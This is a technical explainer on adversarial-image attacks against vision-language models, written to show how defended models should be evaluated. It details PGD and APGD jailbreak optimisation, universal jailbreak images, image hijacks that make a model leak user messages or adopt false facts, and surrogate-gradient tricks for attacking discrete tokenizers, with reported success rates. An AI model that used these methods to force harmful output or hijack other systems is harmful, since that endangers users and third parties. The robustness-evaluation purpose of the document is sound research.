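# Testing whether defended vision-language models resist adversarial images

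## Vision-language models, adversarial images and what robustness means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures, and developers train most of them to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial image is one computed to make the model fail, for instance by answering wrongly or by complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. It can be an ordinary picture with changes too small to see.

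Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial images, and their papers usually report that attacks fail. The defended model may resist these images, or the attack may have been too weak to find the ones that work. To tell which, we first need to understand how an image enters a language model.

### From pixels to text

Most VLMs are adapter-based, meaning that a small trained connector joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). It is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, or a relative such as Google's SigLIP.

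Google's Gemma 3, for example, takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A SigLIP encoder with about 417 million parameters produces a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors, and a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) gives each one the same width as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these 256 "visual tokens" along with the words of the prompt.

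Connectors vary between models. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into a single visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Its developers first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes the common practice as loading an encoder with pretrained weights and training a new connector for each language model. As a result, many VLMs share the same or nearly the same encoder and inherit any weaknesses it has.

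Every step on this path is smooth arithmetic, which makes it easy to attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a version of the whole chain that is differentiable from the image's pixels to the scores the language model gives each possible next token. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore compute a gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of a given answer. The attacker adjusts all the pixels slightly to make the desired answer more likely, then repeats. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

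An early-fusion model breaks the gradient path from its output to the image's pixels, because it converts the image into discrete tokens from a fixed list, called a codebook, and puts them in the same sequence as the text tokens. Meta's Chameleon is the most studied model of this kind. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that a 512 × 512 image becomes 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token takes 13 bits, so the language model receives under two kilobytes about an image that took up 786 kilobytes as raw pixel values.

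The break comes at the choice of token. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, set out the mechanism. An encoder first produces an ordinary continuous vector $h_i$ for each position $i$, and the tokenizer then replaces it with the nearest codebook vector:

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert_2$$

Suppose the codebook is one-dimensional and holds only 0 and 1. Values of 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0. A tiny change in the pixels usually doesn't change the output of this step, so the gradient there is zero. Where the nearest entry switches, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Gradients still flow from the answer back to the tokens, and from $h_i$ back to the pixels, but not through the rounding step between them. An attacker has to use a surrogate gradient, computed by replacing the rounding step with a differentiable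 substitute.

Small adversarial perturbations can survive the rounding, although the missing gradient makes them harder to find. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested UniTok-MLLM, a VLM with a discrete tokenizer, on three sets of questions about images. Its average accuracy fell from 66.9% on clean images to 10.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and to 6.4% at 4 steps.

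From here on, "early fusion" refers only to models with discrete image tokens, such as Chameleon. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) instead applies the term to models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, whose developers mixed images into language-model pretraining from the start, and treats discrete tokens as a separate line of work. Training on images from the start does not by itself interrupt any gradient. Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder and a merger that maps its output into the language model's space, as *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes, so an attacker can treat it like an adapter-based model. Discrete-token models are still in use. The Chinese company Meituan released one in 2026, and *LongCat-Next* (2026) presents it as competitive with specialised vision models.

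### What the attacker may change

The usual rule for how far an adversarial image may depart from the original is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Each pixel in an ordinary colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255 a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 3 may go up to 11 but only down to 0, since nothing lies below black. The attacker can use the full allowance on every value at once. (Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ bound, and papers often write it that way.)

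A budget of eight steps out of 255 per pixel value allows an enormous number of images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. If each can take 17 settings, the number of allowed images has about 185,000 digits. A much smaller budget is enough against an undefended encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares CLIP's accuracy with and without an attack at ε = 1/255, or one step per value. The attack lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on photographs of pet breeds and from 85.7% to 14.7% on a set of general objects. It used ten rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps on the pixels and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

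Some attacks do not limit how much the image can change. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) omits the step that returns the pixels to the neighbourhood of the original, so the image need not resemble anything a person would recognise. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues likewise started from random noise and set ε arbitrarily large. Whether an unrestricted attack is fair depends on the attacker's goal.

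### Aims and access

The attacker's easiest goal is to make the model give any wrong answer. For a model $F$, an image $x$ and a change $\delta$ to the image, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the loss $L(F(x+\delta), y_{\text{true}})$, which measures how far the output is from the correct one. To get a particular answer, the attacker instead minimises $L(F(x+\delta), y_{\text{target}})$. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used this second method, with a budget of ε = 4/255, to make UniTok-MLLM caption ordinary photographs with insults, false financial news and requests for money.

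A jailbreak image is meant to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In the remaining case, the user is honest and the image comes from somebody else. For example, a user asks an assistant to deal with a web page or an email that contains a doctored picture, and the assistant does what the picture's author wanted. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) cites images that cause a model to call calendar or retrieval tools when the user's text does not ask for them. Of the 65 studies tabulated in this survey, 20 mainly concern wrong or manipulated answers, 21 jailbreaks and 14 control of the model's behaviour. Most of the rest concern tampering with training data, which is a separate problem.

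Only some of these attackers need an image that looks innocent. A malicious user has no reason to hide anything, as Carlini and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, because nobody else has to be fooled. A third party usually does have a reason, since the user may look at the picture before the model gets it. (An agent that browses unattended might be an exception.)

When an attack aims to cause wrong answers, the pixel budget is also meant to keep the right answer from changing. If the attacker may repaint a cat as a dog, then "dog" is the right answer and the model has not failed. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the budget as a stand-in for the condition that the picture still shows the same thing. They add that jailbreaks have no such condition, because a model should refuse a harmful request whatever picture comes with it, so there is no natural place to set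 the limit. A defence paper that tests jailbreak images only at ε = 8/255 therefore covers a third party who must stay inconspicuous, but not a malicious user, who can send static that uses all 256 pixel values.

Attackers also differ in what they can get at:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on one model, or one set of prompts, and then uses it on another.
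- With queries only, the attacker sends images to the target and works from its replies.

Some cases fall in between, such as an attacker who has the public vision encoder but not the language model behind it. Jain and colleagues classify 36 of their 65 studies as black-box, which covers both transfer and query attacks, and 16 as white-box.

Evaluators rely heavily on white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, even though outsiders attacking a commercial product rarely have them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, bases this practice on the old cryptographic principle that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the system works. A model that withstands everything a fully informed attacker could do also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may still keep some secrets,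 such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided they are easy to replace and hard to extract.

According to the same guide, evaluations should also be fair to the defence. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to a stated budget, an attack that exceeds the budget has not broken it, even if the result is informative.

### Robustness as a worst case

Ordinary accuracy is an average over a collected set of images. Robustness concerns the worst image the attacker is allowed to use, which random sampling is unlikely to find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately.

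For questions with a right answer, robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{F(x') = y\}\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{F(x')=y\}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly on the altered image $x'$ and 0 if not. The minimum runs over every image within the budget, so an original image scores 1 only if the model answers correctly on all of them. The expectation averages these scores over the original images.

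Nobody can compute that minimum for a large network by trying every variant. What evaluators do is run an attack, which returns one candidate $A(x)$ for each image, and count how often the model still answers correctly. Since $A(x)$ is one of the permitted images, the model's score on it can't be lower than the minimum over all of them:

$$\mathbf{1}\{F(A(x)) = y\} \;\ge\; \min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{F(x') = y\}$$

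A model's accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy on the same test images. If a model still answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on the 1,000 questions is at most 70% and could be as low as zero. Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if the model answers correctly under all of them tightens the bound, but the result is still an upper bound.

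A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. One adversarial image shows that the model isn't robust on that input, since anyone can run the model on it and check, but a failed search doesn't show that no such image exists. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true worst case and what a given attack finds the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and they showed how large it can be. One published defence for small images kept 75% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under its original kind of evaluation, but less than 10% under theirs. Another, which cleaned up photographs before classifying them, fell from 75% to 0% at ε = 2/255. A network trained on adversarial images had the lowest original score of the three, 47%, but it was the one that held up, and they could report only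 that its true accuracy was somewhere below that figure.

The 2023 paper by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues shows that language models, like image classifiers, can appear robust because the attacks used to test them are weak. Two text-based attacks mostly failed to get toxic output from Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid it; the better one succeeded in 6 to 8% of attempts. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were poor, the researchers turned to GPT-2, an older and easier target, and used brute force to collect cases in which a successful prompt was known to exist. The better attack solved 11.1% of these cases and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the known solutions, their failures on Vicuna were weak evidence that it was robust. When the researchers then attacked through images, VLMs built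 on Vicuna produced the toxic text every time.

For jailbreak images, evaluators report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a specified judge decides that the attacker got what they wanted. A measured ASR is a lower bound on the ASR that the best possible attacker would achieve, as long as the judge doesn't count harmless replies as successes.

A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no adversarial image exists within the budget. Such proofs are possible for some networks, mostly ones designed to allow them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that provable robustness was often orders of magnitude lower than the apparent robustness of the best unproven defences, and that a proof covers only the particular images it was made for.

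A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack was strong. An attack that is strong against one defence may be weak against another, since each defence hinders some attacks and not others, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. For instance, a defence may leave gradients that no longer point towards the adversarial images (gradient masking), so that a standard white-box attack fails even though the model is not robust. Evaluators therefore need an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole defended system. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops such attacks for thirteen published defences, starting each time from the question of why that defence might still be vulnerable. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that most defences against jailbreaks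 of language models are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and judges testing to be worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### The defences under test

Three kinds of defence for VLMs come up repeatedly. Adversarial training updates the model, most often its vision encoder, on adversarial images computed during training. Test-time defences change the input, the prompt or the computation when someone uses the model, without retraining it. Circuit-breaker training reroutes the internal representations associated with harmful output, so that the model no longer completes a harmful answer.

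## Optimising an image through the whole model

In the standard white-box attack, an attacker who has a VLM's weights chooses a reply in advance, computes the model's probability of producing it for a given image, and adjusts the pixels until the model does. Stronger attacks mostly change one part of this method, such as the loss, the step rule or the set of prompts.

### The target-text loss

Let $x$ be the image, $q$ the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the reply the attacker wants. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes it a loss to minimise:

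$$L_{\text{target}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. Their negative log-probabilities are 4.61, 0.69 and 0.11, so the loss is 5.40. Most of the loss comes from the first token, and the gradient mainly pushes that token's probability up. If the attack raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32, and a model that samples its tokens writes the full target 73% of the time.

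To get the probability of the third token, the attacker puts the first two target tokens into the model's input, whether or not the model would have written them. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets a single pass through the model produce all $T$ probabilities. The chain rule then carries the gradient back to the pixels. With $h$ for the visual tokens,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

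The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the connector and the vision encoder. The weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. (If the image path contains a rounding step, as in early-fusion models, the second factor needs a surrogate gradient.)

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer computes the same sum with the correct answer as the text, $L_{\text{true}}$, and tries to maximise it.

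### Signed steps and projection

PGD turns the gradient into a new image. In the targeted case it goes down the loss, and in the untargeted case up:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left[x^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}(x^{(k)})\right)\right]$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left[x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{true}}(x^{(k)})\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value.

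Taking the sign of each gradient keeps its direction and discards its size. This suits a budget that limits each pixel value separately. For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change in that value. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$, the loss changes most when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in its best direction. The sum has a term for every pixel value, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

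For example, a pixel might have a red value of 120, with a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. If raising the value makes the target reply more likely, four steps take it to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, which is the limit. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient later flips because the other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 126.

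Multiplying the step size by the number of steps shows whether a published evaluation could have reached the budget it reports. Three steps of 2/255 from the original picture can't move any value by more than 6/255, so a paper that reports robustness at ε = 8/255 after only three such steps did not test that budget. Reaching 8/255 takes at least four steps, and crossing from one end of the allowed range to the other takes eight. Attackers usually run far more. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) used 2,000 iterations with a step size of 1/255 in *Seeing No Evil*.

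### Step size, momentum and restarts

Long steps explore the allowed range quickly but overshoot good images, while short ones can settle on the nearest mediocre image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD with a fixed step usually stopped improving after a few iterations. With extremely small steps, it kept improving for longer but ended up no better. Running many iterations therefore does little to guarantee that an attack was strong.

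One remedy is random restarts, where the attacker runs the attack several times, each time starting from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture, and keeps the best result. Another is momentum, where each step includes part of the previous one, which carries the search through places where the gradient keeps changing direction.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adds momentum and chooses the step size automatically. Write $f$ for the quantity to maximise, which in a targeted attack is $-L_{\text{target}}$, and $\eta$ for the current step size. Under a per-pixel budget each iteration computes

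$$z = \Pi\left[x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x^{(k)}))\right]$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left[x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right]$$

The step size starts at 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel value across the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised $f$, or if neither the step size nor the best value of $f$ has changed since then. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which allows a long first phase of exploration and then more frequent refinement.

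Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the most successful single PGD setting. Switching APGD to a loss that ignores the overall scale of the classifier's scores had a larger effect, lowering the average to 48.5%.

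Small steps also produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, found that saving and reloading an image could break their attack. They fixed this by adding random noise about as large as the rounding error at every step, so that the search favoured images that still worked after rounding. An evaluator who scores the unrounded image may count attacks that would fail once the image is saved.

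### The first results on aligned models

A jailbreaker wants a harmful reply in any wording, which is awkward to optimise for because there is no single correct target. Checking a 200-token reply would also mean generating the tokens one at a time and taking gradients through 200 passes. In their 2023 paper on aligned networks, Carlini and colleagues optimised only the opening of the reply, which takes one pass. They found that a model that had begun with harmful text kept producing it without further optimisation.

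Research that Li and colleagues review suggests why this might work. Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply, and a base model without that training behaves like a safety-trained one if it is given the opening of a refusal. An attacker who gets the model past those first tokens may therefore avoid most of what the training changed.

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all early adapter-based models. They started from images of random noise and ran PGD for at most 500 steps, stopping as soon as the attack worked. It succeeded every time on all four. The attack could change the images by an effectively unlimited amount, but small changes were enough. The average ℓ2 distortion (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and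 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. For a 224 × 224 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical change would be between half a level and three levels on the 0–255 scale.

The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, but these averages differ by a factor of three to five. The test was also lenient, since a reply counted as toxic if the target word appeared anywhere in it.

### One image for many prompts

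An attacker can compute a new image for each prompt or look for a universal image that works with all of them. For prompts $q_i$ with targets $y_i$, the universal image minimises the summed loss:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \sum_i L_{\text{target}}(x; q_i, y_i)$$

A universal image is more useful to an attacker, who can compute it once and hand it to people with no technical skill. As a test of robustness it is weaker, because a single image has to satisfy every prompt at once:

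$$\sum_i \min_x L_{\text{target}}(x; q_i, y_i) \;\le\; \min_x \sum_i L_{\text{target}}(x; q_i, y_i)$$

If a universal image fails against a defence, images made for individual prompts may still succeed.

Universal images can be trained on few prompts. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained one on 25 harmful requests and found that it carried over to 300 others. They also extended the sum over a set of pictures, which gives one perturbation that an attacker can add to any picture of a given kind.

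Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, generalised the universal image so that the target can depend on the prompt. Their method, Behaviour Matching, starts from a function $B$ that assigns a desired output to every prompt $c$ in a set $C$, and solves

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{c \in C} L\left(M(x, c, B(c)),\, B(c)\right)$$

where $M$ is the VLM under teacher forcing and $L$ is cross-entropy. If $B$ is constant, the model writes the same sentence whatever the user asks. If $B$ copies the prompt into a command, the model sends the user's message to somebody else. For a jailbreak, $B$ returns an opening that agrees to the request.

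Some behaviours are hard to specify through example replies. To make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an attacker would need many examples in which this matters, but most questions have nothing to do with the tower. A variant called Prompt Matching avoids this problem by first recording the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token when the false claim is in its text prompt, then optimising an image so that the model gives the same probabilities without the text. The claim shifts these probabilities slightly even when it doesn't change the written answer, and the shift can be used to train the image.

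Bailey and colleagues tested all four attacks on a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, always with prompts they had not used in training:

| Budget | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
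| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Three of the attacks go from almost useless to mostly successful between 2/255 and 4/255, so an evaluation that stopped at 2/255 would have made this undefended model look robust. Merely causing errors takes a smaller perturbation, as CLIP's near-total failure on pet breeds at 1/255 showed. The false-fact column is the least precise because it rests on 20 questions, each worth five points. Images that forced the fixed sentence on one VLM never did so on another.

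### What the opening of a reply leaves out

The jailbreak column also shows a drop in the measured success rate, from 92% at 8/255 to 64% with no limit. This drop can't be a property of the model, because every image allowed at 8/255 is still allowed when there is no limit, so the best possible success rate can't fall. Bailey and colleagues looked at the failures and suspected that the image had overfitted to the training target, because the model wrote the agreeable opening and then didn't answer the question.

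Rahmatullaev and colleagues measured fairly directly how much a compliant opening achieves by itself. One of their baselines uses no adversarial image and only places an affirmative phrase at the start of the model's reply. Four VLMs then went on to produce unsafe text in 14.7% to 45.3% of cases. These rates are well above those without an attack, but they fall far short of Carlini and colleagues' finding that harmful openings lead to harmful continuations. Carlini and colleagues' openings, however, already contained toxic text, whereas the affirmative phrase only expressed willingness to help.

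Scoring replies by how they begin, or by whether they contain a refusal, has the same weakness. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised images for individual requests on LLaVA-7B. They counted 99% of the replies as successes when they searched for refusal phrases, but 70% when GPT-4 judged whether the reply did what the request asked. On MiniGPT-v2 the two figures were 75% and 51%.

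The proxy can also make an attack look weaker than it should. The loss rewards one exact wording, so the search gets no credit for moving towards a different reply that would have served just as well. Rahmatullaev and colleagues tried drawing the target at random from a set of affirmative phrases at each step. Their universal image then succeeded far more often on all four models:

| Model | No attack | One target phrase | Several target phrases |
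|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

A defence paper that used only the single phrase as its target against Phi-3.5-Vision would have measured an attack success rate of about 20% before applying any defence. It could have concluded that the model was already fairly safe, when the rate was low because the target was poorly chosen.

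### Stronger losses, joint attacks and newer models

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, drop the exact wording altogether. At each position $t$ in the reply, they average the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. They then compare the direction of this average, $\mu_t$, with that of $m_t$, a weighted mix of the vectors of the current and later target words. The loss is lowest when the two point the same way at every position:

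$$L_{\text{meaning}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(\mu_t, m_t)$$

A word close in meaning to the target now gets most of the credit. The attack also randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during training and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These steps are meant to help the image work on other models.

A single image optimised on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded against that model on 81.6% of 315 unseen harmful requests from the SafeBench benchmark, compared with 18.4% without any attack. The attack also adds text to each prompt, but that text alone succeeded only 15.9% of the time, so the image accounted for nearly all of the effect. On AdvBench, a set of more blatantly harmful requests, the image succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the added text alone.

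Cui and colleagues also ran an older universal image attack on Qwen2-VL. It scored 0.95% on SafeBench, which is worse than no attack, but it was designed to make a model continue derogatory text, so its failure is little evidence of Qwen2-VL's robustness. UMK, an earlier method that optimises an image and a string of text together, reached 97.8%. Features that help an image transfer to other models can weaken it on the model it was optimised against. Without the random transformations and smoothing, Cui and colleagues' own attack rose to 89.8% on SafeBench, although it fell to 63.3% on AdvBench. An evaluator with the weights should not assume that the attack that transfers best is also the strongest white-box attack.

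Joint attacks optimise text as well as the image. Wang and colleagues alternate between the two. Each cycle takes 50 signed steps with momentum on the image, then runs 20 rounds of word substitutions in a ten-token suffix that follows the user's request. The cycle repeats up to 50 times. On unseen requests, as judged by GPT-4, the joint attack succeeded 80% of the time on LLaVA-7B, compared with 46% for an image alone and 75% for a suffix alone. On MiniGPT-v2, the rates were 85%, 66% and 77% respectively. Testing with images alone therefore underestimates how often a malicious user, who controls both the image and the text, can succeed.

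Li and colleagues perturbed only the image and added two terms to the target-text loss. One lowers the generated tokens' attention to the system prompt and formatting at the start of the input, and the other raises their attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5 at ε = 32/255, the average success rate over four benchmarks rose from 60.4% with the plain loss to 80.9% with both terms. To check that attention was responsible, they took successful images for another model, Qwen-VL, and restored its attention to the system prompt while it answered. Success on the same images fell from 88% to 26%.

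Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent ones. One of its attacks, BAP, pairs an optimised image with an optimised prompt. An automated judge counted it as successful in 39.8% of attempts on Qwen3.6-27B and 22.0% on Gemma-4-26B. These are not white-box rates, because *PHANTOM* reused one fixed set of 1,100 attacks on every model, computed on six VLMs that included Qwen3.6 but not Gemma 4. An attacker who optimised new images on either model's own weights might do considerably better.

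## Getting gradients when the image path is discrete or random

PGD uses the gradient to determine, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the target reply more likely. Early-fusion models round to a codebook, which hides this information because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Random steps, which some defences add on purpose, give a different derivative each time the attacker computes it. Attackers have had remedies for both problems since at least 2018, and an evaluation that omits them is weak evidence of robustness.

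### Why rounding stops the attack

Take again the codebook that holds only 0 and 1, and suppose that the encoder's output at some position is $h = 0.3$. The tokenizer rounds this to $q = 0$. Let the attacker's loss be $L(q) = 4(1-q)^2$, which is 4 at $q = 0$ and 0 at $q = 1$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dh} = \frac{dL}{dq} \cdot \frac{dq}{dh} = -8 \times 0 = 0$$

The first factor, −8, is useful because it means that raising $q$ would lower the loss. But the rounded output stays at 0 for every $h$ below 0.5, so the second factor is 0, which makes the product 0.

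The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves every pixel unchanged, and the model's accuracy under attack equals its ordinary accuracy. Yet raising $h$ from 0.3 to 0.51 would lower the loss from 4 to 0. If a pixel change within the budget can raise $h$ that far, the model isn't robust, but PGD can't find that change because the gradient is zero.

### The real step forwards, a stand-in backwards

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker first runs the model exactly as it is, including the rounding step, to get the output and its loss. To compute the gradient, the attacker then replaces the awkward step with a smooth function $g$ that behaves roughly like it:

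$$\frac{dL}{dh} \approx \left.\frac{dL}{dq}\right|_{q = \text{round}(h)} \cdot g'(h)$$

The simplest stand-in, called the straight-through estimator, is $g(h) = h$, whose derivative is 1. It suits any step whose output stays close to its input, such as compressing an image or replacing vectors with nearby codebook entries.

In the example, the surrogate gradient is −8 × 1 = −8, so the attacker raises $h$. If each step on the pixels adds 0.05, $h$ goes to 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and so on. The real loss stays at 4 until $h$ passes 0.5, then drops to 0. The surrogate gradient is wrong for a tiny change in $h$, but it points in the right direction over a longer distance. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because no single step is exactly correct.

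If the attack uses the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the language model receives 0.3 instead of 0, an input it never gets in use. The search could then settle on values that work only if they aren't rounded. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both passes made their attack ineffective against one defence and many times weaker against another.

One of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke with BPDA was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The defence's designers had built their own attack for these discrete inputs, which left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding on the forward pass but replaced it with a gradual ramp on the backward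 pass. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half that budget.

The designers had also trained a model with this encoding on adversarial images from their own attack, and measured 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA. The same kind of training without the encoding keeps accuracy under attack close to 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model had trained against an attack too weak to be useful.

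### The tokenizer shortcut on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues brought surrogate gradients to Chameleon, which was the only open family of early-fusion models when they wrote in 2024. Their stand-in, the tokenizer shortcut, is a small trained network. Chameleon's image encoder produces 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, and the shortcut passes each vector separately through two fully connected layers. It comes in two versions:

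- The embedding shortcut outputs 4,096 numbers, which go straight into the language model in place of the token's usual vector.
- The 1-hot shortcut outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The language model receives the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, which amounts to a soft choice of token.

Chameleon's training data is not public, so the researchers trained both versions of the shortcut on part of MIMIC-IT, an open dataset of images and instructions. The embedding shortcut was trained to match the vector of the token the real tokenizer would have chosen, and the 1-hot shortcut was trained to predict the token itself. With either shortcut, gradients can flow from the reply back to the pixels. The attack then took 500 signed gradient steps, with no limit on how far the image could change, and kept the image with the lowest loss. The main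 test used one image for each of 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a judge model decided whether each reply was unsafe.

The 1-hot shortcut almost failed because it imitated the tokenizer too well. It gives each token $k$ a score $z_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The derivative of $p_k$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)/\tau$, which is close to zero whenever $p_k$ is close to 0 or 1. When the network is confident, the gradient therefore nearly vanishes again.

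Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 12 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.999994, which changes by about 0.000006 per unit of score. At a temperature of 6, the probability is 0.88 and the rate of change is about 0.0175, roughly 2,800 times larger. Signed steps ignore the size of a gradient, but rounding errors elsewhere in the computation can easily hide one as small as that at temperature 1. If the gap between the scores is wide enough, the computer stores the gradient as exactly zero.

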